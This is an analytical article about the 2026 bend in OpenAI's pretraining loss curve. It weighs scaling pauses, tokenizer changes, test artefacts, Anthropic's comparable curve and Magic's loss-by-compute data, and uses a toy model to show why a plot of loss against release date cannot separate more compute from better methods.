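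A fixed law with steady compute growth therefore cannot produce a sevenfold acceleration. If the exponent, coefficient and floor did not change, ln g, the logarithm of compute's annual growth factor, must have risen more than sevenfold. Compute that had been growing by 50% a year would have to start growing at least 17-fold a year.

The same arithmetic makes the small fall in loss between 2023 and the end of 2025 look odd. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, but if the reducible loss was near 0.40, the loss should have fallen by much more than 0.022 a year at a laboratory that tripled its pretraining compute every year.

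### Possible causes of the bend

Perhaps OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining for a while and then started again. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues from public information that this explains most of the bend, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five to six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for at least one larger run, and possibly several that overlapped.

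On this reading, compute and methods both changed within a few months. Compute jumped because OpenAI could finally use hardware it had not been able to use well, and the methods improved because two years of ordinary research went into the models all at once. gw offers this as the hypothesis other explanations have to beat, without claiming it is definitely true.

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, gives some support to the idea that scale explains part of the break. It came out in early 2025, a year before the break, and according to Mowshowitz its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could therefore reach a much lower loss during the flat stretch by training a bigger model, and part of the flatness reflects its choice to release smaller ones. But OpenAI has not published the compute used to train any model on the chart, so nobody outside the company can calculate how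 much of the break came from scale.

Research might also have sped up, perhaps with help from AI systems. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be after the bend, but AI could still have made a smaller contribution in 2026.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the chart. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If each new token carried 5% more code, for example, the same model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.955, enough to offset two years of progress at the earlier rate. The true decline before 2026 would then have been roughly 0.035 a year, and the ratio between the two slopes would be a little over four.

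An uncorrected tokenizer switch in 2024 could therefore exaggerate the bend by making the first line too flat, but only another switch around the time of the break could make the second line steeper. Willison, a software developer, found an experiment in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 reported the same number of tokens for the same text. These models probably share a tokenizer, so a switch is unlikely to explain the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. The experiment did not cover GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3, the models on either side of the break.

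The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the bend could also be an artefact of the test, and OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. Random variation in a small sample is a weak explanation because every model predicted the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction. A systematic error is harder to rule out. If the later models had trained on copies of the test code, or on very similar code, their losses would drop sharply on this test and hardly at all on other text. A second test set from a different source would quickly show whether the test caused the bend.

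Techkoll reports no matching bend at the corresponding time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's index, both of which combine results from many tests. In an unfinished research note on December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they generate while working on a problem. Improving this skill can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. They suggested that OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, which would allow the indices to stay on trend.

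The missing break in the indices is at most weak evidence of an artefact, because capability had already risen with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were almost equal, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

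### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. The loss falls over time in both companies' charts. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

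Anthropic had a similar but weaker acceleration on different text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's test set produced the whole effect. This also fits gw's explanation that OpenAI's bend is sharp because of a pause that Anthropic did not have.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. OpenAI used it this way with GPT-4. A laboratory can fit a law to small runs, predict the loss of a large one, and judge from past experience what a base model with that loss will be able to do. The forecast does not cover the finished product. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on the Epoch index but barely changed their loss.

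Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A central part of Kaplan's objection was that a limit on loss would give laboratories a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The choice of text alone can change the loss about threefold. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the coding-model company Magic, gives losses for the same four models on three kinds of held-out text. The largest model reached 0.194 bits per byte on private code, 0.383 on research papers and 0.587 on solutions to mathematical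 problems.

Even the shapes of the loss curves are only partly comparable between laboratories. From the smallest of Magic's four models to the largest, the loss fell by 21% on code, 27% on papers and 34% on mathematics. Two laboratories that made identical progress could therefore publish curves of different steepness if one tested on code and the other on mathematics. The date of a bend in a curve should depend less on the test text, so it is the most useful feature to compare.

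### Loss by date and loss by compute

A scaling law relates loss to parameters, data and compute, but the laboratories' charts show none of these three quantities. Release date is a poor substitute because, between releases, a company may multiply its compute by ten or leave it unchanged, adopt a better training method, change the mix of data, or hold back a finished model for months. A plot of loss against release date therefore cannot confirm or refute a power law in compute, whether the curve is bent or smooth.

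A toy version of OpenAI's chart shows how different causes can produce the same bend. Suppose the floor is 0.50, the exponent is 0.15 and compute grows by 50% a year. The loss falls from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 over three years. In the fourth year it drops to 0.75, although the old trend would have given 0.88. The table gives three causes, each of which could produce this drop on its own. The changed-exponent case assumes that the old and new methods reach the same loss at a ten-thousandth of the third year's compute.

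| What changed in the fourth year | Released model | New method at the third year's compute | New method at a ten-thousandth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2.09 |
| Compute grew 23-fold instead of 1.5-fold | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.09 |
| Coefficient fell by 34% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Exponent rose from 0.15 to 0.193 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.09 |

A chart by date contains only the first column of losses, where the three causes look identical. If only compute changed, the models stayed on the original power law, and the curve bent because the company moved along it faster. A fivefold increase in compute combined with methods 4.6 times as efficient would also bring the loss to 0.75, and this combination is closer to what gw describes.

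Another year of data would hardly help distinguish the causes. If compute grew by 50% again, the loss would be 0.735 under either of the first two causes and 0.731 with the higher exponent, a difference smaller than the random variation between runs. The 23-fold estimate also depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 0.60 and the same exponent, compute would have to grow about 100-fold to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.75.

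The other two columns would separate the causes. A company can fill them in by training small and medium-sized models with its new method and comparing them with older models trained with the same compute. The medium-sized run shows whether the method improved, and adding the small run shows whether the improvement grows with scale.

Magic's update plots loss in bits per byte against training compute. The chart includes open-weight models, so a reader can separate the effect of Magic's methods from the effect of more compute. The company reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, on code with 48 times less compute and on mathematics with 127 times less. These compute multipliers reflect the whole recipe, including the training data, and they vary with the test text.

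Magic's losses on code hint that the curve flattens sooner than a power law predicts. Its four runs, labelled 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, have losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. A power law with a floor, fitted exactly to the first three points, gives about 0.185 for the fourth, so the measured loss is about 5% higher than predicted. This evidence is weak because the compute labels may be rounded and three points are too few to determine the floor reliably. The same check is not possible for the curves from OpenAI and Anthropic.

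Raschka took OpenAI's record as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the 2026 models lie on the curve through the earlier ones. If they lie below it, OpenAI would also have to publish smaller runs with the new methods to show whether the curve had moved down or become steeper.
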